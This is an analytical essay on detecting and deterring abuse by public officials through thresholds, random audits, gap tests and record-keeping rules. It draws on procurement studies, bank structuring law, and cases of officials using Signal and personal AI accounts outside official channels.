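Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño dispute the conclusion about shaving. They estimate that the gap above the lower limit accounts for only 44% of the pile at national bodies and 31% at local and regional ones. They also looked for splitting by searching for purchases of similar products by the same body within 45 days. Purchases just below the limit were no more likely than other small purchases to have such a match, though they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier (0.6 percentage points, on a base of 2%). Much of the pile therefore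 comes from neither shaving slightly larger contracts nor splitting that a simple search can find. Some of it may be purchases that would otherwise have gone through a different procedure, such as a direct contract.

How officials avoid the limit probably depends on what they gain from it. Even the simplest Colombian procedure is an auction, so each additional contract requires another auction. Ivars and Olave Cruz expect more splitting in countries where officials may choose the supplier themselves below the limit. So checking the contracts closest to the limit is a reasonable way for an overseer to look for shaving, but it can miss most of the splitting.

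### Whether bunching means abuse

Researchers disagree about how much harm bunching does. Hungary introduced a procedure that gives officials wide discretion over contracts below a certain value. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2024) found that this discretion raised prices and led officials to select less productive contractors, which looks like favouritism.

*Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for Italy. It studies public works between 2000 and 2005, when officials could more easily restrict an auction to invited firms if the project was worth less than €300,000, and more easily still below €200,000. Bodies run by appointed officials bunched their projects just below these limits, while bodies run by elected officials did not. The manipulated contracts attracted fewer bidders and went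 to the same firms more often. But the works finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and the winning firms were less likely to be in financial trouble. When a reform in 2006 moved the limits, manipulation declined and results got worse. The paper concludes that appointed officials were mostly getting around rules that were too strict.

The two Colombian studies also differ. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm at the lower limit, with about as many bidders, no more repeat winners and no difference between estimated and final price. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found little effect on the number of bidders there, but found that the bunched purchases went more often to the purchasing body's regular suppliers. At the tender limit, they found that bunched contracts attracted 3.52 bidders on average, against 6.97 for contracts just above the line, and obtained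 a discount of 4.6% instead of 8.7%. They also found that 46.2% of the bunched contracts ended up above the limit anyway, because Colombian law lets officials enlarge a contract by up to half after the award. The comparison is descriptive, because officials choose which contracts to bunch and those may differ from the rest.

Coviello and colleagues suggest that institutions explain the disagreement, with discretion doing more damage where officials are more corrupt and more good where the rules are unusually rigid. This is plausible but hard to turn into a rule of thumb. In Italy the officials who bunched were appointed, whereas in Colombia bodies under elected mayors and governors bunched more than national agencies. Bunching is good evidence that officials are avoiding a procedure, but an overseer has to check who won, what they charged and how the work turned out to find out whether officials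 are also favouring someone.

### What bunching would look like in a permit office

The same test could apply to the monitor. Suppose the office publishes the yearly threshold from the earlier example, so every official knows that 32 denials among 100 critics' applications will raise a flag. If 1,000 officials were all honest and had a 20% denial rate, only about three a year would finish on exactly 31 denials. If 23 do, about 20 of them are probably keeping count to stay below the threshold.

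The overseer can't tell from this which 20 officials stopped, or why. Some may be hiding a bias, while others may be honest officials who reached 31 denials in November, wanted to avoid the paperwork that follows a flag, and approved a critic's weak application they would normally have refused. A published threshold can distort honest decisions too. The order of the decisions may help separate the two groups, because an official who refuses critics often until autumn and rarely afterwards has a pattern that needs explaining, particularly if the quality of the applications didn't change.

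This check needs many officials subject to the same threshold. An office with a dozen permit officials has too few to produce a useful distribution, so its overseer would have to rely on the sequence of each official's decisions.

### How bank-reporting law handles splitting

American banking law has had a published reporting threshold since 1970. A bank must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. That limit still applied in July 2026, when lawmakers of both parties pressed the head of FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, to raise it. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that a related rule proposal did not include an increase.

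A customer with $18,000 could try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000. The law has three answers to this.

1. Treasury regulations require the bank to add together cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same business day. If both deposits come on Tuesday, they count as $18,000.
2. Splitting a transaction in order to avoid the report is a crime in itself, known as structuring. The provision, U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, also covers attempts and people who help. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or if the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The money itself can be perfectly legal, since what matters is the purpose of evading the report.
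3. A bank that has reason to suspect structuring must generally file a second kind of report, on suspicious activity, and federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell the customer about it.

The two reports complement each other. Anyone can avoid the first by staying below its public threshold, but a customer who does so carefully may prompt the bank to file the second, which is confidential and depends on the bank's judgment.

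The Treasury can also lower the threshold in particular places. In March 2025 it ordered certain money services businesses near the southwest border to report cash transactions above $200, and it later raised that limit to $1,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025). The current order covers listed ZIP codes in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico and runs until March 1, 2027 (Orrick, *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border*, 2026). These limits are also public, but the structuring offence covers attempts to evade such an order.

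The rule that adds transactions together would be the easiest to apply to officials. Spain already does this in procurement. Civio, in *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020), interprets the reformed law as barring an official from giving the same company several small contracts that together exceed the limit. But the choice of what to add matters. The banking rule adds up only one day's transactions, so a customer who returns the next day escapes the automatic report and can be caught only under the other two rules. A monitor that restarts its count every January has the same weakness.

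A ban on structuring would be harder to apply. It works for contracts, since six orders for one kitchen are recognisably parts of one purchase. But a permit denial isn't part of a larger denial, and nearly every honest official also stays below the flag threshold. A rule against deliberately staying below it would need evidence of intent. The assistant's log might occasionally contain some, for instance if an official asks how many more critics' applications they can refuse before the monitor raises a flag.

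A flag on an official could stay secret, as a bank's report on a customer does, but only for a time. An official who learns of the flag on the day the monitor raises it could rewrite notes or warn colleagues, so an inspector may need a few weeks to secure the files first. A bank's report is only a lead for investigators, and the customer may never suffer anything from it. An official who may face discipline, however, has to be able to see the figures and answer them. For example, a false alarm about conservation-area houses may come to light only when the official explains why so many critics live in them.

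### Audits that officials cannot escape

Another approach is to audit everyone, or to choose whom to audit at random, so that staying below a threshold gives no protection. The best-known test is a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*).

Each project normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government's audit agency. After villages had received their funds but before construction began, Olken told a randomly selected group of them that an audit was certain. The auditors read their results aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecution was rare, but officials could be shamed in front of their neighbours.

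Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. A team of engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, surveyed local suppliers about prices and asked villagers what wages they had received. The team then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Because even an honest builder loses some sand and gravel, Olken also had test roads built to estimate the normal loss. These roads served the same purpose as the monitor's baseline.

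Missing spending averaged about 24% across all the villages. The certainty of an audit reduced it by about eight percentage points, a large effect for a measure that did not change the law or anyone's pay. But almost 20% was missing even in the audited villages. One likely reason is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as problems with paperwork, and seldom anything that could prove theft.

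The experiment compared villages that were certain to be audited with villages that were unlikely to be. It therefore shows that officials respond to a much higher chance of an audit, but it doesn't test whether surprise adds anything. The villages certain to be audited had plenty of warning. Only the ordinary audits, at a rate of 4%, were unpredictable, and they evidently didn't deter much.

Permits are harder to audit than roads, because an engineer can measure a road's gravel, but a single refused permit proves little. A better audit would give a random sample of files to a second official, without the applicant's name or the first decision, and compare the results. The two officials would sometimes disagree even if both were honest, so the audit would need to check whether they disagree more often about critics than about other applicants.

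An audit's chance of finding abuse also depends on which files it samples. Suppose an official has denied 28 of 100 critics' applications, 8 of them wrongly and 20 for good reasons. A random sample of 10 of the 100 files will include at least one wrongful denial 58% of the time. If the auditor draws the 10 from the 28 denials instead, the chance rises to about 99%. The auditor would still need denials of other applicants for comparison, but could skip most of the approvals.

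### Where the abuse goes instead

An audit or a threshold may also cause displacement, in which abuse moves from a monitored form or channel to an unmonitored one. Olken found signs of this in Indonesia. About 30% of the households he surveyed had someone who worked for pay on the road project. Relatives of village government officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get this work in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Officials who could no longer pocket the money may have passed it to their families as wages.

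A more innocent explanation is that project heads worried about the audit and hired people they trusted to do the job properly. Olken considers this less likely, because well-connected villagers outside the family should then have benefited too, and there was no significant sign that they did. Relatives of officials also tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs. But he calls this evidence "by no means definitive".

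Brazil's audits of randomly chosen municipalities have reduced the misuse of federal funds. In *Playing Whac-a-mole in the Fight Against Corruption*, Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier found that audited municipalities employed more people in their water services than other municipalities did for the same output. This is consistent with local politicians turning to handing out jobs once auditors were watching the federal money, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers observed staffing and efficiency, not corrupt hiring.

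*Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement* (David-Barrett and Fazekas, 2020) has the clearest figures. It compares similar tenders in more than 100 developing countries before and after 2003, when the World Bank tightened its rules for the purchases it funds, mainly by requiring wider advertising and more oversight. The study treats a tender with only one bidder as a warning sign, because a rigged tender often attracts no one else.

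| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders with one bidder, in procedures the reform covered | 22% | 18% |
| Share of all tenders in less competitive procedures it did not cover | 7% | 10% |
| Tenders with one bidder, in those other procedures | 61% | 81% |

Officials moved some purchases to the other procedures, where competition became much weaker, so the first row alone makes the reform look more successful than it was. When the figures are pooled, about 25% of tenders had one bidder before the reform and 24% after it. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with the study's conclusion that evasion largely cancelled out the gains.

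*Anti-corruption interventions in development aid* (Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, 2018), an earlier version of the study, also reviews other cases. In one, audits led officials to hold fewer auctions and award more contracts directly, perhaps because an auction involves more steps at which an auditor can find a mistake. In 2013, Serbia made open tenders the default and required officials to seek permission for any other procedure. The share of non-competitive procedures fell from 28% in 2012 to 5% in 2014. Serbia may have had a better result because it also restricted the ways officials could avoid open tenders.

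Officials can also act before a control takes effect. Colombia bans direct contracting for about four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that direct contracts fell by 95% during the ban, so officials obeyed it. But the number of direct contracts roughly tripled in the two weeks before the ban, and the researchers could not detect any reduction over the whole cycle. Small purchases, which remained legal, rose by 18% during the ban. An office that announces in January that a monitor will start in March should expect a similar rush beforehand and keep the February decisions for comparison.

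All these studies could detect displacement only because someone also recorded the other channel. The World Bank had data on its less competitive tenders, and Olken asked villagers who had worked on the road. A monitor that tracks only permit denials would show denials of critics falling to the baseline, even if the official had started delaying their applications or attaching expensive conditions instead. The office therefore needs to measure several kinds of adverse treatment from the start, including kinds that have no flag threshold.

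### Published, secret and randomised thresholds

Publishing the flag threshold has advantages. Officials know what will bring a request for an explanation, outsiders can check that the monitor treats everyone alike, and officials who adjust their decisions to stay under the threshold may cluster visibly below it. But biased officials also learn how much abuse they can commit in any one year without being flagged.

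Keeping the threshold secret removes that information, at least at first. But an official who finishes a year with 29 denials and hears nothing has learned that 29 is safe, and can try 31 the next year. The threshold can also leak, and the people most likely to know it are managers and the staff who run the system. If the abusive official is the head of the office, secrecy may protect only against abuse by subordinates.

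Another objection is that secrecy is unfair, because people should be able to know the rules by which others judge them. One reply is that the rule against discrimination is public and the threshold only determines when somebody starts to look, much as a tax office doesn't publish everything that prompts an inspection. This is convincing if a flag leads to nothing worse than questions, but much less so if flags affect promotions. If no outsider can see the threshold, a manager could also quietly lower it for an unpopular official or raise it for a friend.

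The office could instead draw a new threshold at random each year. Suppose it picks a whole number from 30 to 36, each equally likely, and keeps the result sealed until the year ends.

| Flag threshold | False alarms a year among 1,000 honest officials | Chance per year of flagging an official who denies at a steady 28% | Chance per year of flagging an official who always stops at 31 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
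| Fixed and published at 32 | 3 | about 22% | 0% |
| Drawn each year from 30 to 36 | 3 | about 18% | about 29% |

Honest officials are no worse off on average. The monitor becomes slightly less likely to catch a biased official who ignores the threshold, but an official who always stops at 31 now has about a 64% chance of being flagged within three years. Officials also can't use past escapes to predict the next draw. The range has to be chosen with care. Drawing the threshold from 28 to 36 would produce about nine false alarms a year, even though that range is centred on 32, because the number of honest officials flagged rises steeply as the threshold falls.

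An official who knows the range can still stop at 29. That leaves an excess of 9 a year, which a running total would typically flag within two years. To remove the safe zone entirely, the office could also review a few randomly chosen officials each year, whatever their figures. These audits would also let the monitor's designers estimate how much abuse it misses, because they would otherwise have no sample of unflagged officials.

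Drawing the threshold at random treats like cases differently, since two officials may each have 31 denials in different years and only one may have to answer questions. Most people accept this in airport searches and tax audits, where the search itself is not a punishment. To stop anyone from adjusting the threshold after seeing whose count is close to it, a body outside the office, such as a court of auditors, could publish the method and range in advance, make the draw, and deposit the result before the first decision of the year.

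## Moving decisions to channels the assistant cannot see

Running totals, random audits and sealed thresholds all rely on the office's own record of its decisions. An official can avoid them through off-system decisions, which are made or agreed where the monitor has no record of them. How much this hides depends on what the official moves off the system.

Sometimes officials move only the discussion to a private channel and still record the decision where the assistant can see it. For example, a permit official and a councillor might agree in a private chat to refuse a critic's roof terrace. The official then enters the refusal as usual, giving the neighbours' loss of light as the reason. The assistant still counts the refusal, so its comparison of refusal rates is unaffected, but it can't see the evidence of motive. That evidence matters most when an official harms a critic with a single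 decision, because there is no pattern to detect.

In other cases nobody records the decision. A critic applies for a permit, an official says at the counter that the application has no chance, and no outcome is logged. This keeps the critic from getting a permit without creating a denial that the monitor could count. The application usually still leaves a trace, such as a front-desk entry or a fee receipt.

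Abuse is hardest to trace when there was never a case file. An official might phone a café owner and mention that another letter to the newspaper could lead to an inspection. An inspector who can choose among hundreds of restaurants might pick the one whose owner spoke at a council meeting. The visit may produce a report, but there is usually no record of the decision to inspect that restaurant and leave the others alone.

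### The gap test

Over four years, critics file 400 applications with the permit official who denies 28% of them. An even-handed official would deny about 80, and this one denies 112. With all 112 denials in the log, the excess was four standard deviations and the monitor raised a flag. If the 32 excess denials all happen at the counter and never reach the log, it shows 80 denials in 368 decisions. At the 20% baseline, about 74 denials would be expected, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so the official is less than one standard deviation above the baseline.

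A gap test checks for cases that should have a recorded decision and do not. Here the overseer compares the 368 decisions with the 400 applications that the front desk received, and finds 32 without an outcome. Some loss is normal, because applicants withdraw and clerks misfile things. If the normal rate is 1%, about 4 of the 400 should be missing, with a standard deviation of

√(400 · 0.01 · 0.99) ≈ 2.

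The official's count is 28 above the expected number, or about 14 standard deviations. The normal approximation is rough for counts this small, but an exact calculation also makes luck an extremely unlikely explanation.

The test is this strong because honest officials deny many applications but lose very few. Over 400 applications, chance typically changes the number of denials by 8 and the number of missing files by only 2. If the office flags anyone with 11 or more missing applications from critics over the four years, it will wrongly flag about 3 in 1,000 honest officials. An official with the usual four losses could then hide about six denials without being flagged.

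An official could still leave some excess denials in the log and hide the others. The monitor can counter this by counting every missing application as a denial. The baseline then rises from 80 to about 83 to allow for normal losses, and the official's total of 112 is about 3.5 standard deviations above it.

The test needs a deadline, since an application that arrived last week may not have an outcome yet. If the office allows 90 days for a decision, every older application without an outcome counts as a gap. This also catches an official who never refuses critics' applications but leaves them undecided. The normal loss rate should come from other officials' files, because otherwise a careless official's own losses would raise the rate used to judge them.

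The comparison works only if the official does not control the list of applications. An online form, or a cashier who takes the fee, creates an entry that the official cannot prevent. If the official also opens the post and registers the applications, the 32 may appear on neither list, and the comparison will not reveal them. It also fails if the official talks critics out of applying.

For inspections and telephone threats, there is usually no independent list of cases that should have an outcome. An overseer can use a city's list of restaurants to check whether recorded inspections fall on critics too often. But most restaurants go without an inspection in any given month for good reasons, so the overseer can't tell from a missing entry whether inspectors never visited a critic or visited without recording it.

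An office that has no list of expected inspections can sometimes create one. If the assistant draws up each week's inspections, at random or by risk, and inspectors have to give a reason for any departure from the list, the office can check for listed inspections with no report and unlisted ones with no explanation. This only helps with visits that someone records or complains about. If an official makes a threat by telephone, the phone company's records may show that a call took place, but not what the official said. The best witness is the person who received the call, who needs a safe place to complain.

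### When a gap is innocent

A large gap in the records shows that something went wrong, but the cause may be a mistake. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, lost nearly a year of text messages to and from Gary Gensler, then its chair. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) reconstructs how this happened.

1. In July 2023 Gensler's phone stopped communicating with the system that managed the agency's devices, although it otherwise worked normally and Gensler used it regularly.
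2. In August the IT office introduced an automatic rule to wipe any phone that had been out of contact for 45 days, on the assumption that nobody was using it. Four routine reports listed Gensler's phone as inactive, and nobody resolved the matter.
3. On September 6 the system removed the agency's applications from the phone. The text messages survived this step.
4. IT staff who wanted to help Gensler quickly then reset the phone to its factory state, which deleted the messages and the phone's own logs. The last backup was from October 2022.

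The inspector general attributed the loss of Gary Gensler's text messages at the SEC to avoidable errors and did not accuse him of misconduct. Someone who knew only the result might well have suspected a cover-up. The messages of the agency's most senior official were gone, along with the logs, and the IT office had returned the phone to the vendor before anyone notified the inspector general. The Washington Examiner's *SEC loses trove of Gary Gensler texts due to ‘avoidable’ errors* notes that under Gensler the SEC had also fined banks and brokerages billions of dollars for failing to preserve this kind of message.

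Because the logs were missing, neither the SEC nor its inspector general could determine why the phone had lost contact in the first place. Missing records can also weaken a finding that clears someone. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) relays a Wired story about a whistleblower's claim that staff of the US DOGE Service, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk brought into government, had entered sensitive systems at the National Labor Relations Board. According to Wired, a government report stated that they had not, but also that the agency had deleted the records that would have shown any such access.

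The SEC recovered some of Gensler's messages from the people he had texted with. Staff listed 34 employees they thought he texted most, and the IT office searched those employees' phones. Two officials at other agencies supplied screenshots of 49 exchanges. The SEC Office of Inspector General reviewed about 1,500 recovered messages and judged most of them to be federal records. Gensler and the staff had said the texts were usually about things like scheduling and transport, but the office found multiple exchanges about the substance of the agency's work. An overseer should therefore be careful about accepting anyone's description of missing material, even from people who did nothing wrong.

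An overseer can often tell an accident from concealment by checking which records are missing. The reset deleted everything on Gensler's phone, whether or not it was embarrassing. Suppose the permit official also handled 1,600 applications from people who are not critics. A server failure that destroyed 8% of files would remove about 32 applications from critics and 128 from everyone else. If the official is hiding denials of critics, 32 applications from critics will be missing, but only the normal 16 or so from everyone else. The overseer can also write to the 32 critics and ask what happened.

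### Outside messaging and the 20-day rule

Most well-documented cases of officials leaving the official system involve messaging apps, and officials usually move the discussion there. American law does not forbid this outright. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and preserve adequate records of their decisions, whatever the format. An official who creates a record in a non-official account must copy it to an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. The National Archives' *Memos to Agency Records Officers (AC Memos)* lists a May 2025 memo on records in third-party messaging apps and a September 2025 toolkit for assessing compliance.

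Departments can set stricter rules. The Pentagon, for example, forbids staff to use unapproved apps for non-public information, with narrow exceptions. But the 20-day rule relies on officials to forward the messages, and those who want to hide something have a reason not to.

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a personal phone to send details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. The group had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. When the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, asked for the messages, the department supplied only part of the chat, in screenshots taken twelve days after the strikes. By then Signal had deleted the messages about the strikes. Hegseth declined an interview and would not give the inspectors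 direct access to the phone. The department had a fuller version compiled by the White House, but refused to share it because it was not a Pentagon record. The inspectors had to rely on the transcript published by the journalist's magazine, *The Atlantic*.

The inspectors concluded that Hegseth and his office had broken the 20-day rule. A department lawyer blamed a pressing work and travel schedule but supplied no documents to support this. The strikes were well documented in official records because the military commander had emailed the plan over a classified network the evening before. But the senior officials' discussion was in the chat, and the inspectors had a full transcript only because someone had been invited by mistake.

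Nobody knows how common it is for Pentagon staff to use outside apps against the rules. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven earlier reports that had found staff doing this. Of their 48 recommendations, 22 were still open. The inspectors asked the department's intelligence office to assess how widely staff used such apps. The office replied that it could not, partly because of privacy concerns, and offered to put two questions to managers in a survey tentatively planned for 2027. The inspectors rejected this as too late and too limited.

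One of the seven reports contains some evidence about motive. It concerned the director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team inside the Pentagon, who regularly used an unauthorised app for official business. Four of the director's 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people used the app to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules. This is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide anything, since the four described a perception and the other seven did not report it.

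In June 2026, after a lawsuit, the State Department released material from 13 more Signal chats. NDTV's *Trump Asked Officials To Drop Signal. His Inner Circle Ignored His Advice* describes a group run by the country's top military officer that deleted its messages after eight hours, and another with 17 members, including the vice president, that deleted them after a week. With an eight-hour setting, someone has to copy each message on the day it arrives, so the 20 days help little. The screenshots show little of what the groups discussed. According to Mediaite's *Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio Stayed on Signal Chats*, the White House called Signal an approved app, and the officer's spokesperson said that he used it for administrative and coordinating matters within the department's rules.

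It can be unclear whether an agency keeps even ordinary text messages. *When Records Vanish, So Does Accountability*, by American Oversight, a campaign group that sues for government records, recounts that the Department of Homeland Security first told the group it no longer preserved officials' texts. Months later the department said that statement was wrong, but gave no evidence that it had kept the texts the group wanted. Its policy required officials to preserve texts by taking screenshots, which lets an official whose conduct is in question choose which texts are kept.

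Staff at the US DOGE Service regularly spoke over Signal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New disclosures reveal how DOGE actually worked* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. The article mentions that the app can delete messages, but does not report that anyone at DOGE deleted them. It draws on a lawsuit over about 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants that DOGE had proposed to cut. DOGE members testified that they only advised, but the endowment's acting chair had told one of them in an ordinary email that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding a project. If that exchange had taken place in a disappearing chat, it would have been harder to establish who made the decisions.

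The least tested allegation is the one that comes closest to involving a discretionary decision about a particular case. In November 2026 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to five agencies about possible deletion of official messages. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026) reports that Raskin cited a Signal exchange between the FBI's top lawyer and an associate of the president's eldest son about a fraud investigation that may have been under way. The agencies had not responded when the article appeared. A decision to open or drop an investigation may never produce a file that a monitor could count.

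These cases suggest that an overseer could expect to recover mostly fragments from other people's phones afterwards. None of them establishes that an official used an app to hide patterned abuse.

### What an official gains by leaving

A simple model helps to explain when better monitoring drives abuse out of the system. Let 100 stand for the penalty an official suffers if someone proves the abuse. Inside the system, the expected penalty is 100 · p, where p is the chance that the monitor flags the official and the abuse is proven. Outside it, the official faces a chance q of discovery and also a cost c, such as the trouble of working without files, templates and colleagues. The official leaves when

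100 · p > c + 100 · q.

Suppose c is 10 and q is 20%, so the total loss from leaving is 30. If every correct flag leads to proof, the yearly test gives p = 22% at three standard deviations and 54% at two.

| Controls | Expected penalty inside | Cost and risk outside | The official's choice | What the official faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at three standard deviations | 22 | 30 | stays | 22 |
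| Threshold at two standard deviations | 54 | 30 | leaves | 30 |
| Threshold at two standard deviations, and a gap test that raises q to 60% | 54 | 70 | stays | 54 |

Lowering the threshold more than doubles the expected penalty inside the system, but the official now faces a loss of only 30 because he can move the decision outside. The stricter monitor deters officials who would gain between 22 and 30 from the abuse and has no effect on those who would gain more. It also raises many more false alarms. Further improvements inside the system would deter nobody else unless the office also made the outside channel riskier or more burdensome, as the gap test does in the last row.

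The numbers are invented, and real officials often misjudge their chances. The model also leaves out the fact that an arrangement outside the system usually needs someone else to agree to it, and that person may later talk. Still, the procurement studies found the same kind of movement when auditors tightened one channel and left another open.

The cost c can even be negative, because outside apps are often more convenient. If an app saves the official effort worth 15, moving to it costs only 5 in total, and a dishonest official will move even under the weaker monitor. Honest colleagues will use the app too, because it works better. The DoD Office of Inspector General found a good deal of this. When the pandemic began, for example, some staff used unauthorised video services and their own laptops because their part of the department was not ready for mass telework. The inspectors' first recommendation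 was to provide approved tools that meet people's needs and are easy to use. In the model, this raises c. It should also reduce innocent use of outside apps, so any use that remains deserves more suspicion.

Honest staff may also leave monitored channels out of fear. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly using AI to monitor government comms* summarises a Reuters report that some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that DOGE was using AI to search workplace apps for hostile remarks about Donald Trump or Elon Musk. One manager reportedly warned staff to be careful what they typed. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve its administration but was not using it in personnel decisions. Employees who believe that a monitor exists to test their loyalty have a reason to avoid it even if they are not abusing anyone. An office that wants staff to keep using monitored channels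 should limit the monitor to comparing decisions and tell staff about that limit.

### Personal AI accounts

An official can also use a private account with a public chatbot to draft a denial letter, then paste the finished letter into the office system. The monitor still counts the denial, but the office has no record of the drafts or the official's questions, including any that would reveal a motive. If the office assistant declines to draft a denial, a public chatbot will probably write it in a minute.

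Public servants use such tools. Gallup found that 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at work in late 2025, though this figure includes approved systems. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who use AI in their jobs rely on publicly available tools, though not necessarily through private accounts, while less than a quarter of public organisations had adopted AI. More directly, Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* found that in public offices that offered little support for AI, 64% of enthusiastic users had used personal logins at work, and 70% used AI without their manager's knowledge. Kiteworks sells data-security products, and its figures cover only the keenest users in the least supportive offices.

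These surveys measure use and provide little evidence of motive. Thomson Reuters attributes the practice largely to slow procurement, since staff can open a consumer tool at once but may wait a long time for an approved one. Some of this use is authorised. The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency used ChatGPT for work in 2025 under a temporary exception to the agency's own block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). An overseer therefore learns very little from noticing that an official's letters always arrive in the system fully written, because many honest colleagues probably work the same way.

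### When AI prompts and logs are records

The law may not protect what an official typed, even inside the official system. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on August 21, explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. That depends on how the agency uses the material, for example whether it relies on it in a decision, circulates it or brings it into its own systems. The guidance binds federal agencies, so a city permit office would have to look to state or local law, which raises the same questions.

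| Material | Likely a federal record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and circulated or used for official purposes | Kept only for the employee's convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Research results that the agency never acts on |
| Audit trails (logs of queries and results) | Captured by the agency and used, for example, in an investigation | Merely stored in the AI system, or kept by an employee as a memory aid |

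To choose which humanities endowment grants to cut, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether each one related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to begin its answer with yes or no. The wording of that prompt is good evidence of the criterion they applied. Because they used the answers to make the choice, such prompts would probably count as records under the guidance if an agency system held them. But an agency does not necessarily "receive" material that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude merely retains, so a prompt in a private account may fall outside the agency's files even if it shaped an official decision.

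The treatment of audit trails is more worrying for a monitor. Some AI products let employees switch their own audit trail on or off. The National Archives also considers an agency that logs everything its employees do on an AI platform. Keeping this log does not make it a record, but it becomes one if, say, the security department suspects an employee and captures that person's log for an investigation. Until then, the agency may be able to dispose of it without the approved schedule that records require. The permit official's bias shows up only after several years of decisions. If the office deletes its logs after six months, the evidence will be gone before anyone has grounds for suspicion.

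An office whose monitor uses the log every week could argue that the log serves official business from the start and is therefore a record. The guidance doesn't discuss this situation and leaves the judgment mainly to each agency. Even if the log is a record, the office could destroy some of the material early, because records that serve only to create a later record can be destroyed once the later one exists. For example, a draft refusal might be deleted on the day the official signs the final letter. Forethought's proposal to designate government AI logs as federal records would settle whether the log is a record, but Congress or the archivists would still have to set a retention period long enough for a pooled comparison.

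The guidance also repeats an older duty that applies whether or not an agency uses AI. Agencies' record-keeping policies must ensure that staff document substantive decisions they make orally, in person or by telephone. A refusal at the counter of a federal office therefore needs a written note, and a gap test is one way to check whether anyone wrote one.

### Channels that officials must use

The obvious remedy is to require officials to work in a channel that keeps records. Simply banning other channels has worked poorly. Pentagon leaders issued repeated memos on information security between 2016 and 2023, and inspectors still found staff using outside apps. The SEC announced in April 2023 that it would remove the texting app from its phones, but didn't do so until March 2024, nearly seven months after it lost Gensler's messages.

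Capture software is more promising because it does not depend on the official's memory or goodwill. After a judge ordered Secretary of State Marco Rubio to try to recover messages at risk of deletion, the State Department began installing LeapXpert on senior officials' phones. NDTV reports it is designed to save Signal messages even when they are set to disappear. But the department installed it on government phones, and Hegseth had used a personal one.

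Greece has gone further by denying legal force to unpublished decisions. Since 2010, public bodies have had to upload many kinds of decision to a public website called Diavgeia, where each receives a unique number. Article 4 of the law, as translated in ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Law on Transparency Clarity Program*, bars officials from executing such a decision until it is online. The OECD's *Di@vgeia* describes decisions as not valid unless published. Acts that must appear in the official gazette take effect through the gazette instead.

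The designers considered penalising officials who failed to publish decisions, but feared that Greek officials would ignore the law as they ignored many others. Eteron's *The Transparency Program*, an assessment based on interviews with the people who built the system, explains that they made validity depend on publication so that nobody would have to chase offenders. A contract made outside the system cannot take effect, which makes it almost worthless to both sides, so the company that won it wants the decision online as much as the official does.

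Treating unrecorded decisions as void works much less well for denials. An official who grants a permit needs it to have legal force, but an official who wants to harm a critic only needs the critic not to get one. Voiding an unrecorded refusal leaves the application pending, so the critic still has no permit. The Greek list of decisions that officials must publish includes the issue, postponement and amendment of building permits, but does not mention refusals.

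An office could reverse the incentive by treating an application as approved if the log contains no decision by the deadline. An official who wanted to refuse a critic would then have to record the refusal, where the monitor can count it. But this rule could also approve an unsafe building because a clerk was ill, and it would let an official help a friend by doing nothing. A safer rule would pass every overdue application to a second official and send the overseer a list of them. The critic would wait longer but would get a decision from someone else, and the list would provide the data for the gap test.

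A similar rule could cover some of the abuse that never had a case file. The office could make fines valid only if someone logged the inspection order, with a reason, before the inspector set out. Unrecorded visits could still annoy a critic but could not lead to a fine. Real emergencies would need an exception, and the overseer would have to watch whether critics' restaurants had more emergency inspections than others. No rule about validity can stop threats made by telephone, because threats have no legal force in the first place.

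The Greek system also leaves a lot outside its mandatory channel. A journalist who uses Diavgeia told Eteron that it excludes bodies such as the Bank of Greece, and two of the people who built it want a restricted version for confidential spending, which the public site does not cover. The law also keeps decisions containing sensitive personal data off the site. That may be right for the people concerned, but it prevents outsiders from checking how officials treated them. A closed log would let an overseer check these decisions without making them public.

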